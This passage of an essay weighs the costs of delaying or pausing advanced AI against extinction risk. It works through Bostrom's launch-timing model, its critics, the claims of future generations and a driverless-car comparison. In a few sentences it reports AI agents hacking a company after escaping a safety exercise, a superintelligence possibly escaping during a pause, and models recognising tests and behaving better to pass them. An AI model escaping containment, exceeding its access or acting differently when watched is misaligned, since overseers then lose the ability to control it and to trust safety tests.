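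Some critics see Covid as a reason to do less about AI. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, warns in his subtitle that "rushed regulation is bad regulation". He argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with the dangers of AI. He sees AI as a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, national security and other fields, rather than "one" AI to regulate.

Lind's approach makes sense for a faulty medical chatbot, which regulators and courts already know how to handle. It is less suited to a system that could act in every field at once, and prosecution would be impossible after human extinction. Covid is also an odd example of a panic, since the disease was real and deadly; it better illustrates a real danger to which governments may have responded badly.

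The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* makes that second complaint. It argues that governments acting to prevent a catastrophe can relabel their failures as necessities and push the costs onto others, and that Covid gives little reason to trust regulators to resist political pressure. This objection is serious because all the models assume that someone spends the money well. If officials waste half of it, each dollar buys half as much safety, and a programme that barely passed the cost-benefit test will fail.

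### Spending money and slowing AI

Together, these calculations suggest that the case for precaution doesn't depend on precaution being cheap. Someone who accepts a 5% estimate of the risk and believes that safety spending works can defend spending a far larger share of income on it than households pay for home insurance, even without counting benefits to future generations. But the calculations cover only money spent on mitigation, so they can't simply be applied to a pause or a ban, where most of the cost is lost economic growth.

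In Jones's model, spending on safety doesn't change how fast AI makes people richer. He assumes that companies will develop AI and asks only how much to spend on making it less dangerous. His August slides list slowing down as a possible way to reduce the risk, but he leaves that question for later.

If a country spends 1% of its GDP on safety research for ten years, the cost ends when the programme does, but delaying AI by a year leaves people poorer than they would have been in every later year, for as long as the faster growth would have lasted. The 4% in the Covid benchmark was lost economic activity, so it resembles the cost of slowing AI more than the cost of the research budget that Jones uses it to support.

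*The Economics of p(doom)* compares building advanced AI with not building it, and the result depends almost entirely on how much extra wealth benefits people who are already rich. If that benefit shrinks fairly quickly as wealth grows, as Growiec and Prettner think most evidence suggests, the planner in their model would build AI only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%. If it shrinks more slowly, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of welfare, the planner would accept a risk of up to 45%.

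Shulman and Thornley list very cautious regulation of technology as one of the burdens a democracy might refuse, because it could deprive people alive today of better goods and cures for disease. Their calculation, like the others, does not count people who would die waiting for those cures.

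## When delay itself costs lives

If advanced AI could cure most diseases and slow ageing, the deaths during a delay would be part of the insurance premium, which would then no longer be small. People who make this argument can accept that AI might kill everyone, but they add that everyone now alive will die anyway without AI.

### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing AI to risky heart surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation still has heart disease. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics of AI development often use but which a person can refuse to play and stay healthy. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could find cures for all diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

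His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, Bostrom supposes, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. After a failed launch, everyone dies at once. If *x* is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

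(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40. If AI cured some diseases but did little about ageing, and people had 60 years left, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below about 33%. If AI added just two years, the threshold would be a little under 5%, which is roughly the median researcher's estimate of the risk. The argument therefore depends on how many years AI would add, and nobody has evidence that medicine can stop ageing, with or without superintelligence.

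### How long to wait

Bostrom also considers launching later, after safety research has lowered the risk. Each year of research makes the launch safer, but some of the people waiting for it die of other causes.

Let *d* be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%), *a* the yearly chance after a successful launch (1/1,400, or 0.07%), and *r* the rate at which research lowers the risk. Life expectancy is highest if people wait until the risk has fallen to

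(*d* − *a*) / (*d* + *r*),

and launch immediately if it is already lower than that.

Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. Another year of research would lower the risk by 2 percentage points. A person who waits has a 2.5% chance of dying that year, but they lose a very long life only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is also about 2 points. Waiting is barely worthwhile, and the best time to launch is in eight months, when the risk will have fallen to 18.6%, slightly more than the one-in-six risk of Russian roulette.

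The table shows the best delay in some of Bostrom's other cases.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 50%, future years discounted by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
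| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 1 year | 1 year |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If research removes only 1% of a 50% risk each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by half a percentage point, which is too little to outweigh the harm of waiting. If research removes 99% of the risk in a year, too little risk remains after that year to justify waiting longer. The longest delays are justified at intermediate rates, when research is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes many years.

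Discounting means giving less weight to years of life that are further away. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 1.8 times as much as one of 40 years, because most of the extra years are centuries off. Launching immediately then beats never launching only if the risk is below 44%, compared with 97% without discounting. People who discount the future therefore have reason to wait longer. The effect can reverse if life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, because they would want that better life to start soon.

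Bostrom also allows for people who value each extra year less than the one before, and who would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. This lengthens most delays, but only modestly. However, the level of caution he takes from health economics is mild. If distant years counted as much as near ones, someone that cautious would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining lifespan, a gamble many people would surely refuse.

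### Move quickly, then pause

In a more detailed version of the model, safety research speeds up after developers have built a superintelligent system but before they release it, because researchers can study the system itself. In one scenario, they remove 30% of the risk in less than four months and a quarter of the remaining risk over the following year. After that, progress slows to 5% a year and later to 2%.

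If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan in this scenario is to pause for about 16 months and then launch, with a remaining risk of about 10%. If the decision-maker can also speed up development, Bostrom finds that the best plan is often to build the system as soon as possible and then pause. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's pacing plan is also based on the idea that extra time is most useful when researchers have advanced systems to study, but he wants companies to slow down before they get that far.

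The case for hurrying depends on assuming that all the danger comes at launch. In its model, an unreleased superintelligence can't hurt anyone while researchers study it. But OpenAI's agents hacked another company after escaping from a safety exercise, and a more capable system might escape during a pause meant to make it safe. In Gan's model, where running a dangerous system carries a risk every month, a year of safety research usually does the most good at the beginning.

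Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. Each system fails a test with a probability equal to its true chance of causing a catastrophe, so very dangerous systems fail repeatedly and developers know to wait. Testing improves the best policy, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by revealing a danger. But current models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better because of it. If a superintelligence did the same, it would pass more often than it should, and developers might launch too early.

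Bostrom is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead over competitors, because such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. He worries that a government moratorium could push AI work into the military, and that pausing too early would make people less willing to pause again when it mattered. These concerns are sensible, but he also thinks the current leader is only a few months ahead, and the best pause in his own model can last more than a year. A pause that long would probably need help from governments.

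A pause could also go on forever because nobody wants to be the one to end it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. In the model, the risk falls during the wait, so the best remaining delay gets shorter. It therefore doesn't stay at "three more years", as one reader feared. Politicians may find it harder to stick to the date.

### What a year's delay must achieve

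A simpler calculation gives a rough minimum for how much a delay must reduce the risk of extinction. At 170,000 deaths a day, 62 million people die each year, about 0.75% of the 8.3 billion now alive. If a successful launch would have saved all of them, a one-year delay results in 62 million deaths. Lowering the risk by 0.75 percentage points saves the same number of lives in expectation, so the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than that.

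To make up for a year's deaths, a one-year delay would have to remove 15% of the risk for someone who puts it at 5%, and three-quarters of it for someone who puts it at 1%. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, even removing the whole risk wouldn't be enough. At the current rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year delay, so it would have to lower the risk by 7.5 percentage points. On this calculation, a slowdown as long as Plan A's could make sense to someone who puts the risk at 50%, but not to someone who puts it at 5%.

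These figures are close to the most harm a delay could do, because they assume that AI would end all death at once. If it could eventually prevent only half of all deaths, the break-even reduction would be about 0.38 points. Even if new treatments took ten years to reach everyone, a one-year delay would extend that to eleven and still add a full year's worth of preventable deaths.

Years of life matter as well as the number of deaths. Most people who die in a given year are old, and without a treatment for ageing, curing what killed them might give them ten more years on average. In an extinction, the average person would lose 40 years. Counted in years of life, the break-even reduction would then be about 0.19 percentage points.

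The launch might also fail, in which case hurrying would have saved nobody. If there is a 20% chance of this, the expected death toll from a year's delay is 50 million instead of 62 million. The toll would be even lower if existing AI systems kept helping medical researchers during the delay. But the calculation assumes that people use the delay to make AI safer. If they don't, even a short delay causes deaths without reducing the risk.

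The calculation also shows that Bostrom's timing model greatly exaggerates the harm of a short delay. He assumes everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times the actual number. The average person has about 40 years left, but most people alive today will die decades from now, whereas the model spreads their deaths evenly over time.

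With the actual death rate, which rises slowly as today's population ages, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is roughly ten years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would be about 7% instead of 18.6%. The 97% threshold doesn't change, because it depends only on life expectancy. But Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are usually short is weaker than his tables suggest.

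### Longer lives or higher incomes

Longer lives can justify much more risk than higher incomes can. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. The decision depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner accepts a much larger total risk.

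By a rough calculation, a longer life can justify a greater risk of death than more wealth can. At $10 million per statistical life, each of an average person's 40 remaining years is worth about 4.5 times what an American consumes in a year. If an extra dollar becomes a quarter as valuable to someone each time their consumption doubles, even unlimited wealth would raise that multiple only to 5.5, which would justify a risk of death of at most 18%. Doubling the person's remaining years at their present income would justify a risk of up to 50%, because the extra years are worth as much as the first ones.

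If the value of an extra dollar only halved each time consumption doubled, there would be no such limit, and becoming a hundred times richer would justify a risk of about 50%. When that value falls more quickly, even much faster growth hardly changes how much risk the planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* will accept.

The most persuasive argument against delay is that it would postpone medical advances that could save lives. The prospect of enormous economic growth is a weaker reason to gamble with everyone's life, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money and lose everything if they die.

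### Objections to Bostrom's argument

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and considers little besides the length and quality of their lives. Häggström cares about future generations, and he thinks most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance of living to 1,000.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and that a calculation based on years of healthy life leaves this out. Bostrom replied that people also want their parents to live. That is a fair answer about parents who are already old, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which he agreed would need a separate analysis.

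Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to approve before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. The surgery comparison works against Bostrom here, because operating on an unwilling patient is a crime even if it improves the patient's chances. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that patients make the final decision but may still want someone to work out the odds for them. People with cancer haven't agreed to a pause either, so voters would have to consider the risks of waiting as well.

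Those patients would have good reason to want an earlier launch than their grandchildren would. In Bostrom's formula, if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, someone with ten years left gains from an immediate launch at any risk below about 48%. For someone with sixty years left, the limit is about 13%. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. But the people who gain most from an early launch would be imposing the risk on children who could safely have waited.

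Another reader took the 97% threshold literally and imagined giving 3% of people a life expectancy of 1,400 years by killing the other 97%. In the simple model, this is as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone, because average life expectancy is the same. Almost everyone would find it monstrous, and anyone who cares about future generations would find the launch even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors. Bostrom answered that the threshold concerns life expectancy and doesn't mean that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added more complicated models because the simple one ignores fairness and people's aversion to risk.

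He also suggested that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress. Many people would agree, but the distinction doesn't clearly help the case for an early launch. Developers who release a system that they know may kill everyone are doing more than allowing technology to progress. If causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, a death from AI should count for more than a death from disease during a pause, and a delay could be justified even if it achieved less than the break-even calculation requires.

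Several readers pointed out that superintelligence isn't the only route to longer lives. Bostrom acknowledges that if people became confident that medicine would soon slow age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. He doesn't estimate how likely that is, and he said in the discussion that progress on longevity had so far been slow.

Long life might also be available only to a few. One reader supposed that only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400. Average life expectancy would then hardly change, and almost no risk would be worth taking. Another reader worried about outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. Bostrom observes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. On his assumptions, that possibility strengthens the case for launching, but it would weaken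 the case if the survivors led miserable lives.

Kulveit expects people to quote the paper loosely, as support for speeding up AI. Häggström complains that Bostrom can always reply to critics that he was only exploring one point of view. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the discussion, he said that he wouldn't necessarily endorse the view that only existing people matter, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. Exploring one view in this way is reasonable philosophy, but the paper also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without adding that this depends on whose interests count.

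### People who don't exist yet

The surgery comparison fits each living person but not the human species. Everyone alive today will die without a medical breakthrough, but humanity won't, because new people replace them. A patient who dies in surgery can leave children behind, whereas a failed AI launch would kill the children too.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, imagined earlier generations reasoning as Bostrom does. If people in the year 1300 had found an elixir with a 10% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 90% chance of killing everyone, drinking it would have raised their life expectancy, but probably nobody would be alive today.

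Bostrom himself reached a very different answer in 2003 by counting all the people who might ever live. Galaxies last for billions of years, so if humanity could eventually settle them, a delay of a few years would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible future. He concluded that lowering extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1% of a future lasting a billion years.

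The two papers reach different conclusions because they start from different moral assumptions, so they don't contradict each other. Bostrom had already written in 2003 that someone who cared only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, so that those people could live long enough to benefit.

Counting future people still wouldn't justify waiting forever, since something else might destroy humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these other dangers against the risk from AI. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, while AI risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Humanity's chance of survival is highest if it waits 29 years and launches the AI when the risk is just under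 1%. On this view, a permanent ban could be a mistake if humanity needs superintelligence to survive or to reach other stars.

Few people hold either view in its pure form. Habryka argued that governments already look after future people, for example by planning to store nuclear waste safely for centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on benefits for people now alive. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people asked the plainest version of the question didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. Both sides have a point, since most people care somewhat about future generations but wouldn't give up everything for them.

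Even a modest concern for future generations changes Bostrom's results. A reader reran his first timing model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of anyone who might come later. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, by which time the risk would be about 6%. They could still expect to live about 1,000 years. No case in the table then favoured an immediate launch, and every delay grew by at least four years.

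### Driverless cars

Driverless cars show how caution about a new technology can lead to deaths. An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. Suppose a company had a driverless car that killed 20% fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and could replace every human driver at once. A regulator who kept it off the roads for a year would allow about 7,300 deaths that the car would have prevented. Waiting ten years for a much safer car would allow about 73,000, with very little benefit if the company could have released the first version and improved it later.

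The people who die because a safer technology was delayed are hard to identify. If a driverless car kills a pedestrian, the victim's name is in the news, but nobody can say which of last year's crashes a driverless car would have avoided. Regulators who respond only to the deaths they can see may therefore be too cautious. People who favour a pause in AI development should likewise count patients who might have lived without it when they estimate the harm it would do.

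The comparison fails when we consider the harm from releasing the technology too early. A company can start with a few hundred self-driving cars in one city. If the cars turned out to be twice as dangerous as human drivers and already did 1% of the country's driving, they would cause about 370 extra deaths a year. Officials would see this in the crash records and could take the cars off the road. Nobody can test a superintelligence on 1% of humanity and be sure of containing the damage, and if it caused extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

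Engineers can compare deaths per mile for driverless cars and human drivers, but until a superintelligence exists, no one can measure how many lives it would save. Driverless cars are a much better comparison for systems that read scans or design drugs, because doctors can test the results on a small number of patients and stop if something goes wrong. Holding back superintelligence while letting these systems continue would avoid some of the deaths that delay would cause.
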